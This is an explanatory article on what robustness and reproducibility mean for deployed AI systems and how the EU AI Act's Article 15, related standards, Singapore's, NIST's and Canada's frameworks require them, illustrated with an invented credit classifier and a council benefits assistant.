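# Robustness and reproducibility requirements for deployed AI systems

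## What robust and reproducible mean for a system in use

Governments and standards bodies ask that artificial intelligence (AI) be robust and reproducible once people rely on it. An AI system is robust if it keeps working well enough when its inputs or surroundings change. Its results are reproducible if an outsider can obtain them again using the documented system and method. Both ideas are older than AI, as engineers test bridges under load and laboratories check each other's measurements. They are harder to apply to AI, partly because an AI system's behaviour comes more from data than from written rules, and partly because many systems keep changing after they are tested.

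People demand robustness because AI systems often do well in testing and badly in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) collect several cases in *Beyond generalization*. One model graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists did, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Another diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by relying on incidental details, such as hooks at the edge of the image, that do not indicate the disease in another hospital.

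Reproducibility matters most when somebody disputes a result. If a lender's system rejects a loan application, then approves the same application when staff enter it again, neither the lender nor the applicant can tell which decision was wrong.

### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

An AI system is the whole product in use, made up of one or more models and their prompts, data sources, tools, filters and ordinary software. A model is a component of that system, a mathematical function whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) are set by training on data. The same distinction appears in the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added.

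In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. They point out that failures can arise from several components interacting, so a good test result for the model alone may be weak evidence that the product is robust.

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) calls these two roles "AI solution providers" and "organisations". Under either set of terms, one organisation can have both roles.

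Two invented systems illustrate these terms. The first is a credit-scoring classifier at a consumer lender. It uses an application form and a credit history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default, and the lender refuses the loan if that probability is above a cut-off. The lender's staff built the classifier, so the lender is both provider and deployer. They retrain it every quarter on the latest repayment records. Its parameters stay fixed between retrainings, so it does not use continual learning, in which a model's parameters change while it is in use.

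The second is a benefits-advice assistant on a town council's website. Residents type questions about housing or disability benefits and get answers in plain language. A software firm (the provider) sells the assistant to the council (the deployer). The firm rents access to a language model from a supplier and adds instructions, a searchable store of current benefit rules and a filter that blocks answers on other subjects. It has little say over when the supplier updates the model.

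### Robustness as a relation with four parts

In everyday speech robustness belongs to a single thing: a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. Freiesleben and Grote argue that this leaves too much open to be of use. On their account a robustness statement needs a target (whatever should stay stable), a modifier (whatever changes), a domain (the range of changes that count) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$, over the domain $D_M$ and with tolerance $\alpha_T$, if and only if

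$$d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M.$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance between the target before and after the change. The notation $do(M)=m$, from the mathematics of causation, means that the tester sets the modifier to $m$ instead of waiting for that value to occur.

Suppose the lender wants to know how missing income figures affect its classifier's scores. It can isolate the effect by taking complete applications and scoring each one twice, once with the income figure and once with it deleted. Comparing past applications that have the figure with those that lack it would mislead, because people who leave it blank may differ in other ways from people who fill it in. A deliberate change to an input, made to test robustness, is called a perturbation.

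In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) bring the idea closer to regulation. They separate the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what" and stress that both depend on the environment in which the system operates. Together the two accounts divide "is it robust?" into four questions: which performance, against which changes, in which setting, and within what tolerance? Freiesleben and Grote's modifier and domain both belong to the question about changes, while the question about setting comes more from Tamponi and colleagues.

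The lender might make the following complete claim, given here with invented figures. On complete forms, the classifier flags 70% of the applicants who later default. For applications made through the lender's own website, that share falls by at most three percentage points when up to one form in ten lacks an income figure. A test that finds 68% when one form in ten lacks the figure supports the claim. A result of 60% when a third of the forms lack it does not contradict the claim, which covers only up to one form in ten. If the lender starts buying applications from a price-comparison site, the old test does not cover that new setting.

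The words "for all" make the formula a worst-case condition, so a single perturbation that breaks the tolerance violates it even if the average over many perturbations is good. The formula also uses a distance, which counts improvements as well as declines. The lender is unlikely to object to an improvement, so a practical claim usually limits only the decline.

Whether a system counts as robust can depend on the choice of performance measure. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter that selects harmless clips for children with a system that detects shoplifters. For the filter, precision matters most: the share of clips it lets through that are harmless. Rejecting some acceptable videos matters less. For the shoplifting detector, an operator may prefer recall, the share of actual shoplifters it catches, and accept false alarms. Precision and recall often trade off against each other,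 so a system can keep one steady under a perturbation while the other drops sharply. The amount of change that is tolerable also depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Robustness matters only if the system already performs adequately. A classifier that approves every applicant is stable under any change to the form, but it is useless. Tamponi and colleagues therefore start from a trained and tested system whose performance under standard conditions is known. Stable performance also does not guarantee stable individual predictions, which Freiesleben and Grote treat as a separate target. If a perturbation makes five correct decisions in a hundred wrong and five wrong decisions correct, accuracy stays the same, but ten people receive a different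 answer.

### "Under any circumstances"

Official definitions are often much looser than this. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines an AI system as robust if it keeps performing as well as before "under any circumstances". A note includes hardware failure among those circumstances. The European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework for companies, uses the same phrase and explicitly mentions people or machines that interact with the system adversarially.

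No existing system fits the phrase if it is taken literally. PDPC wrote in its 2020 framework that "No model can be perfectly robust" because it is not possible to detect every modification to the input. It also warned that a model that learns continually may behave unpredictably because it keeps changing. ISO/IEC also moves away from the literal reading in its technical report. Right after the definitions, it asks "To what degree is the system required to be robust?", and the first step of its test procedure is to state the robustness goals and the metrics for judging them. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the milder "under a variety of circumstances" in its framework for managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC uses "locally varying conditions" in a draft for a later part of its own series.

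The four-part account has two weaknesses that favor the broad wording. First, a provider that may choose the changes, the setting and the tolerance can choose easy ones, pass, and call the system robust. This is a real danger, but the phrase "any circumstances" does not remove it. No finite test can cover every circumstance, so in practice the provider still picks the tests, and it no longer has to write down which ones it picked. Second, the four-part account does not cover anything outside the stated domain, whereas NIST also asks that a system in an unexpected setting keep potential harm to people low. That demand seems right, and any serious requirement should include it separately.

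Tamponi and colleagues worry about this arbitrariness and propose standards that would identify the relevant risks in particular fields of use. ISO/IEC's more modest safeguard is to let stakeholders approve the criteria before testing starts. At the lender, the risk department could decide how many missing figures the classifier must handle, so that the team that built it doesn't choose the criteria for its own test.

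### Natural and adversarial changes

Researchers commonly divide robustness into two kinds by the source of the changes. Natural robustness concerns changes that arise in ordinary use, such as noise, bad lighting or a different mix of applicants. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that somebody designs to make the system fail. In one medical example that Freiesleben and Grote cite, noise too faint for a human to see leads a model to classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so being able to send queries to a model can be enough to attack it, even without access to its internals.

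Natural changes and attacks need different tests because they follow different statistics. If one odd phrasing in a thousand draws a wrong answer from the benefits assistant in ordinary use, the council may accept that error rate. But an attacker who finds the phrasing will use it every time, so the damage can't be estimated from the one-in-a-thousand rate. Owotogbe and colleagues make the general point that a good result under one type of change does not establish robustness under another. Which type deserves the effort depends on how the system is used. Freiesleben and Grote note that a maker of self-driving cars must defend against attacks that hardly concern an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

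Some natural changes build up slowly. Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from a dry cough and a lost sense of smell would have been less suited to detecting it by the end of 2022, when those symptoms had become less common.

Loan applicants learn what raises their credit score and adjust, for instance by making small financial transactions that lift it without making them any likelier to repay. This does not fit neatly as either noise or deliberate attack, because the applicants are not attackers in the usual sense but would not have changed their behaviour without the model. Freiesleben and Grote class this under shifts that the model induces. They describe a loan model that was fair across groups at first but after a few months produced higher interest rates for marginalised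 groups, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it. A lender that tests only for noise and deliberate attack would miss this.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and traceability

Repeatability means getting the same result again with the same system, input and conditions. Reproducibility means that an independent party gets the same result from the documented system and method. Traceability means being able to link an output to the model version, data and settings that produced it. These definitions are close to PDPC's 2020 definitions, but other communities use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" differently, so a test report can mislead a reader who assumes a different meaning.

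The oldest of these usages comes from metrology, the science of measurement. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994) defines repeatability and reproducibility as kinds of precision, meaning how closely independent results agree. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator measures identical items with the same method and equipment, in the same laboratory, within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the method and items stay the same, but the laboratory, operator and equipment differ. ISO treats these as the two extremes, under which a method's results vary least and most.

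Repeatability and reproducibility each have a numerical limit. Two results obtained under repeatability conditions should differ by no more than the repeatability limit $r$ 95% of the time, so a larger difference is suspect. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two results has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and $r$ is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\,\sigma$.

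AI systems in service often operate under conditions between those of repeatability and reproducibility, which metrologists call intermediate precision conditions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines these as the same procedure and location over a long time, while calibrations, operators and measuring systems may change. The council's assistant meets these conditions when staff ask it the same question in March and September and the supplier has moved to new hardware in between. However, the current edition of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) still covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. That includes a default probability, but a paragraph of advice on housing benefit would qualify only once somebody decides how to express the difference between two paragraphs as a number.

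Computer scientists borrowed these concepts from metrology but have used the terms inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results a different team has confirmed. Until May 2020, "replicated" meant that the second team had used the original code and data, and "reproduced" meant that it had developed its own materials independently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences, so the meaning of a badge depends on its date. Even the current sense of "reproduced" is weaker than the metrological one, because the second team may reuse the first team's entire setup.

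PDPC's 2020 framework distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility by who does the checking. The organisation checks repeatability internally, while reproducibility requires an independent verification team that uses the same AI method and works from the organisation's documentation. If that documentation includes the stored model, the team only has to run it again. PDPC also recommends files that replicate each step of the model's development. With those, the team could try to train the model from scratch, but matching the original results would be much harder. Under repeatability, PDPC also lists checking that a decision stays the same when the tester alters the applicant's race or gender, but this check changes the input, so by the definitions above it tests robustness.

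A year later, PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021) still listed repeatability and reproducibility as separate principles. AI Verify now covers both with a single two-part definition. The first part is that a system consistently performs its required functions under stated conditions for a specific period, which engineers ordinarily call reliability. The second is that an independent party produces the same results "given similar inputs". This combines reproducibility with some robustness, because the inputs need not be identical. ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems blurs the terms further by classifying robustness under reliability. Under AI Verify's definition, a company could therefore offer a year of steady operation as evidence of "reproducibility" even if no outsider had ever reproduced one of its results. Readers of such a claim need to check which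 part of the definition the evidence supports.

PDPC calls a model traceable if its decisions, and the datasets and processes behind them, are documented in an easily understandable way. Without these records, nobody knows what to run again to reproduce a result. Even with them, reproduction can fail. The council may have logged exactly which model version produced a disputed answer and still be unable to obtain that answer again because the supplier has since withdrawn the version. PDPC regards robustness as essential enough to build into deployment to some extent, but considers reproducibility and traceability more resource-intensive measures that may suit only particular features.

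### Why one property does not bring the other

Robustness and repeatability vary independently. Suppose the firm replaced the benefits assistant's language model with a lookup table of a thousand exact questions, each with an answer that a benefits officer has approved. The table returns the same text for the same question every time, including for an auditor with a copy, and tracing an answer to its source takes seconds. But a resident who types "housing benifit" gets no answer, because the misspelt question is not in the table.

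A language model can be robust without being repeatable. It writes by sampling, drawing each next word (or piece of a word) at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability. If a user asks ten times whether a student can claim housing benefit, the model may give ten differently worded answers, all of them correct, even when the question contains a typo. Those answers would fail a repeatability check on wording but might pass a robustness check on correctness. Making the model always choose the most likely word would remove much of the variation, but it would not correct wrong answers.

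Whether the assistant is repeatable depends on what counts as the same result. If the firm compares only the verdict (eligible, not eligible, depends on the course), the ten paragraphs match and the assistant is repeatable. The verdict is probably the right thing to compare for a resident, but a court that wants to know exactly what the council told somebody on a given day will care about the wording.

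Agreement between results is not evidence that they are correct. ISO states that precision does not relate to the true value, and gives the example of a chemical method that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur from a sample. Laboratories that use this method may agree closely with one another, but they will all report too little sulfur. Similarly, if a credit classifier has learned an unfair pattern, every auditor who runs it will get the same unfair results.

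Measuring robustness depends on reproducibility, because the firm has to know how much the assistant's answers vary on an unchanged question before it can tell what effect a typo had. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly in 90 of 100 runs, and a misspelt version of it in 87 of 100. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so chance alone could easily have produced the three-point drop. ISO similarly warns that a difference between the test results of two batches of material does not show a difference in quality if measurement variation can account for it.

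## What laws and governance frameworks require

Most documents that call for robust and reproducible AI are voluntary. The main exceptions are the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, and a Canadian directive that already binds federal departments. The AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems robust. It has no equivalent rule on reproducibility, although the guidelines that preceded it mentioned both.

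### Guidelines before the law

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the group's seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, included reproducibility. The group defined this as whether an AI experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions, which metrologists call repeatability. It also suggested that developers keep replication files to make this easier to check. The guidelines were voluntary, but Tamponi and colleagues describe the AI Act as building on the group's work.

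The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles a month later. Governments that sign up agree that AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. This is easier to test than "any circumstances", because a provider can at least list the misuses it foresees. The principles also call for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, but do not mention reproducibility. They are a recommendation and are not legally binding.

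Singapore's 2020 framework, which has separate measures for repeatability, reproducibility and traceability, is also voluntary, as is the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. Organisations that follow NIST's framework demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, record how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development, and include robustness in their safety metrics. The framework discusses reproducibility mainly as a difficulty, in an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software. NIST wants the testing process to be repeatable, whereas the EU experts had wanted the system itself to behave repeatably. NIST's version is easier to satisfy because a provider can fully document a test even if the system's outputs vary between runs.

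### Whom the AI Act binds, and from when

The Act's robustness rule covers only high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party check.

If the lender operates in the EU, its classifier is high-risk because Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The benefits assistant is harder to categorize because Annex III covers systems that evaluate a person's eligibility for public benefits on behalf of an authority, but not systems that only explain the rules. An assistant that asks residents about their income and then tells them they do not qualify comes close to evaluating eligibility.

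The provider has most of the duties. It must design the system to meet Article 15, write the technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess the system's conformity with the Act before release. For credit scoring, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider makes this assessment without an outside body. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system in operation and keep its logs. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

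These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change the wording of Article 15. According to the recitals, the standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and national enforcement authorities were all late, and keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance more than the legislators thought justified.

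If the first unit of a type and model lawfully reaches the market or enters service before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to that type and model only once its design changes significantly. The lender could therefore put its classifier into service in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 for years, but quarterly retraining would end that exemption if it counted as a significant design change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so if the council's assistant is high-risk, the firm and the council must comply by then even if its design hasn't changed.

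The amendment also affects companies that build on another company's model. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its components must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. This change could help a firm that rents its language model from a much larger company, though the Regulation does not specify whether the agreement must include notice of model updates.

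For AI inside regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

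Article 15 has five numbered paragraphs in the official text, which is on the *Article 15* page of the European Commission's help desk for the Act. Some of the literature still uses the different numbering from the Commission's 2021 proposal. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, cite the duty of resilience as paragraph 3, but it is paragraph 4 in the Regulation.

Paragraph 1 contains providers' main duty, which is to design and develop high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It gives no figure for "appropriate". The level of performance must stay consistent, but individual outputs may change. When the lender retrains its classifier, some applicants' scores will change, which this paragraph allows as long as the classifier stays about as accurate and robust as before.

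Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not the provider, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking bodies among others. It sets no deadline. Tamponi and colleagues take this paragraph to mean that such benchmarks and methods are still lacking, which seems a fair reading.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. That paragraph covers only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. The provider does not have to state how large a drop in performance it considers acceptable.

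The first of paragraph 4's three parts requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from contact with people or other systems. The European Commission's plain-language summary of the article leaves out "as possible", which makes the duty sound absolute, but the summary has no legal force. The second part gives backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require them. The lender might, for instance, send applications to a human underwriter whenever its feed of credit histories fails.

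The third part of paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. Such feedback loops are well known in lending. A lender sees repayment records only for the people it lends to, so if its classifier wrongly rejects most applicants from one district, the lender never collects the records that would expose the mistake. The next version of the classifier then learns from data with the same gap.

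It is unclear whether this part covers the lender. Its classifier changes only at the quarterly retraining, which might not count as continuing to learn under a narrow reading. The loop works the same way whether the classifier learns continuously or is retrained each quarter, so a provider would be unwise to rely on that reading. Even if the narrow reading is right, the general duty in paragraph 1 still applies.

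Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with components already trained by someone else) and adversarial examples. Adversarial robustness therefore falls mostly under this paragraph, and natural robustness under paragraph 4. Neither paragraph clearly covers loan applicants who game their score, since they are authorised to apply and their forms contain no errors.

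Under Article 42 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a high-risk system that fulfils the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15(5). This does not apply to the accuracy or robustness requirements.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) also finds the level of detail in Article 15 uneven. The article names particular attacks but leaves accuracy and robustness abstract. The study divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, and four raters classified each one. They judged that 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI and that the other 60 concerned processes or documents. Six of Article 15's eight requirements addressed AI risks, an unusually high share. The raters found no explicit requirement about distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the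 data it receives in use, although this is one of the most common reasons for a system to fail. The figure of 27 is approximate, because all four raters came from the same institution and they agreed least on which requirements address AI risks.

### Reproducibility without the word

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not use the word "reproducibility", but three duties partly stand in for it. Article 15(1) requires consistent performance. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to document the system's design, data and test procedures, and to keep dated and signed test reports. Article 12 requires that the system be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. Schnitzer and colleagues derive a traceability risk from Article 12, because the logs should help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk.

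Suppose a rejected applicant complains to the authority that supervises the lender. The logs may show which version of the classifier produced the score, and the documentation shows how the lender built and tested it. The authority can demand the documentation and the datasets, and it has some powers to test the system. It might be able to reproduce the score, but Articles 9 to 15 do not require the lender to make sure that it can. Smaller companies can also submit their documentation on a simplified form, as the 2026 amendment confirms, which could leave an outsider with less information.

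Omitting a duty to reproduce every output exactly is defensible, because anyone who builds on a rented language model would struggle to meet it once the supplier withdrew that version. However, the legislators could have limited the duty to decisions with legal effects on a person. A lender that runs a credit classifier on its own machines could meet that narrower duty without much trouble.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose and systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Reproducibility here counts against the provider. The legislators did not define "reproducible", so it is unclear whether the word covers a forbidden image that a system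 produces once in a thousand attempts.

The EU text that does include a commitment to reproducibility is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. It covers models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. In the safety and security chapter, which is for providers of the most capable models, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.

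All three describe the evaluation, as with NIST's framework. A supplier's evaluation of its language model could be reproducible even if the benefits assistant built on that model answers the same question differently from week to week. The code is also voluntary. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, says the code gives no presumption of compliance.

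### The standards and their present status

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. Providers may prove compliance in some other way, but few will want to.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had warned that writing a technical standard from scratch can take a long time because many stakeholders, including small companies and civil society, must reach consensus. The standards bodies then decided to speed up the work. Under the plan in CEN-CENELEC's *Update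 on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group drafts the text, and a draft that does well in the public enquiry skips the formal vote. Comments from that enquiry are held until the standard's next version, so a known mistake could remain in the first edition.

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the steps to become a harmonised standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets out how an organisation that provides AI systems should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. The standards bodies approved it in June 2026, and the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through an implementing decision. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management,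 but following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or robust enough for Article 15.

Accuracy and robustness were originally covered by one draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, but are now separate projects. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, still lists that draft as "Accuracy and robustness". Comments on it closed on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and had no part on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects returned as new projects on 4 August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German institute's catalogue, lists robustness as Part 5, and a second DIN entry lists accuracy as Part 4.

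Sources that say prEN 18229-2 covers robustness describe a superseded plan. The Official Journal cites neither that draft nor its two successors. In October 2026, the European Parliament counted EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, and the rest were still in development.

Draft standards for related duties are further along than the one for robustness. The cybersecurity draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue page, iTeh's *prEN 18282*, gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. The logging draft followed on 28 May, according to iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*. The robustness project started just under sixteen months before the high-risk rules apply, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years to get from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. This comparison is a little unfair because the robustness drafters can presumably reuse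 much of the earlier text, but the timetable looks tight.

### Is Article 15 too vague to comply with?

Tamponi and colleagues think that Article 15 gives providers objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. They expect that providers, each left to interpret the duty alone, will make arbitrary choices and comply superficially. Suppose the lender keeps its three-point tolerance for missing income figures, and a competitor with a similar classifier accepts a drop of ten points. Both test honestly, pass their own tests, carry out their own conformity assessments and declare that they comply. A regulator who thinks ten points is too many has no figure in Article 15 to cite.

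Schnitzer and colleagues regard the Act's abstract requirements as a deliberate choice. In EU product safety law, legislators set essential requirements and leave technical specifications to standards bodies because the state of the art keeps changing. The Act also covers every sector, and a tolerance that suits credit scoring would be meaningless for a system that reads X-rays.

Tamponi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a legislature can hardly prescribe one robustness test for every sector. They compare two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. In one, testers used six kinds of adversarial manipulation to attack a classifier that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, testers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tried it on American X-rays. Both studies used the same performance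 measure before and after changing the images, but the tests had almost nothing else in common, even though both classifiers detect disease.

Tamponi and colleagues agree that the Act should not set thresholds, but they object that the planned standards are nearly as general as the law. The Commission itself requested concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. The JRC, however, wanted a small number of requirements that apply across sectors and are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

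They propose layered standards instead. A general standard would fix the terms and principles, and standards for particular fields would list the perturbations that matter there. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks to which providers could contribute. This would give the lender specific perturbations and tests to work from, but the standards bodies would have to write a standard for each field, and they needed more than three years to get one into the Official Journal. The repository could grow faster, but contributions to it would only be informative, so following them would bring no presumption of compliance. Providers would also have an incentive to contribute tests that their own systems pass.

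Leaving the detail to standards also gives important decisions to committees that few outsiders follow. The European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up this problem with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Deciding how many loan applicants a system may wrongly reject is partly a judgement about fairness, and those applicants have little say in a technical committee.

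The charge of vagueness holds for now, because the reply to it depends on a robustness standard that does not yet exist. Legislators acknowledged this when they cited late standards as a reason for postponing the rules. A standard would answer most of the objection if it explained how to derive a tolerance from the harm at stake, but not if it only required providers to define their own criteria. Compliance is possible either way, because a provider can choose and justify its own tests, but until the standard is published the provider has no assurance that a regulator will accept the justification.

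### Canada's directive and a comparison

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before launch, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry more duties. From the second level up, for example, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary of it. At every level, the department must test for unintended bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterwards.

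The directive sets no robustness threshold either, but it does specify which steps each impact level requires. It also contains an unusually practical rule for reproducibility. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version, and the government keeps the right to access and test those versions for an audit or investigation. A Canadian department would thus be better placed than the EU council to rerun a disputed decision after the supplier had moved to a newer version. The rule is much harder to apply to a language model that runs only on its supplier's computers than to software that a department can store.

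| Instrument | Addressed to | Legal force | Robustness | Reproducibility, or what stands in for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group guidelines (2019) | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary | Part of one of seven requirements | Named, in the sense of repeatability |
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments and organisations active in AI | Non-binding recommendation | Appropriate function in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Traceability |
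| Singapore's framework (2020) | Companies | Voluntary | Named | Repeatability, reproducibility and traceability as separate measures |
| NIST framework (2023) | Any organisation | Voluntary | Part of showing that a system is valid, reliable and safe | Repeatable and documented testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 and related articles (2024) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, with fines | "Appropriate level", kept up consistently over the lifecycle | Consistency, documentation and logs |
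| EN 18286 (2026) | Providers of AI systems | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of compliance on quality management | Management processes only | Documented processes |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary, without a presumption of compliance | External validity of evaluations | Reproducible evaluations |
| Canada's directive (2019) | Federal departments | Binding on departments | Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards | Access to every released version of proprietary software |

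None of these instruments sets a numerical tolerance for robustness, so the lender will have to choose its own figure before December 2027 and record its reasons in a form a regulator can check.

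## How a requirement becomes a routine check

To turn a requirement into a routine check, somebody has to choose a tolerance. They also have to decide exactly what to claim, how to test the claim, what to record, who is responsible for the result and what should prompt a new test. Official frameworks give fairly detailed help with most of these other decisions.

### A claim about the benefits assistant

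The firm that sells the benefits assistant and the council that uses it might turn the principle into a check as follows. The figures are invented.

| Step | What the firm and the council write down |
|---|---|
| Principle | The assistant should be robust. |
| Claim | When a question contains one or two spelling mistakes, the share of correct verdicts (eligible, not eligible, depends) falls by at most three percentage points. The claim covers questions typed in English on the council's website. |
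| Test | Benefits officers write 200 questions with correct verdicts. A script adds spelling mistakes to a copy of each question, and the assistant answers both versions. |
| Threshold | A drop of at most three points. In addition, no wrong date in the answers to 20 misspelt questions about appeal deadlines. |
| Record | All questions and answers, the result, the date, and the versions of the language model, instructions, rule store and filter. |
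| Person responsible | The firm's product manager runs the test. The council's head of benefits approves the threshold beforehand and can switch the assistant off. |
| Repeat | After any change to the model, instructions, rule store or filter, and every month on 50 of the questions. |

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to define the claim before choosing a test. A team that starts from its testing tool may spend its time swapping synonyms and moving commas, even though the council's residents mostly misspell the names of benefits.

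The record lists the parts of the system separately because any of them can make the answers worse. If the drop grows from two points to six in June, and the instructions, rule store and filter have not changed since May, the firm has good reason to suspect the language model.

### AI Verify's outcomes, processes and evidence

The 2025 version of AI Verify has a checklist covering eleven governance principles. Each item has an outcome (what the company wants to achieve), a process (the steps to get there) and evidence (the documents or measurements that validate the process). The company marks each process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Five items cover most of what is needed for the assistant's claim.

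Item 3.6 is about repeatability. The company gives the model the same input several times and checks that the outputs stay within "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". For example, the company could ask the assistant each question ten times and require the same verdict at least nine times. AI Verify notes that the item is not relevant when the model is due for retraining.

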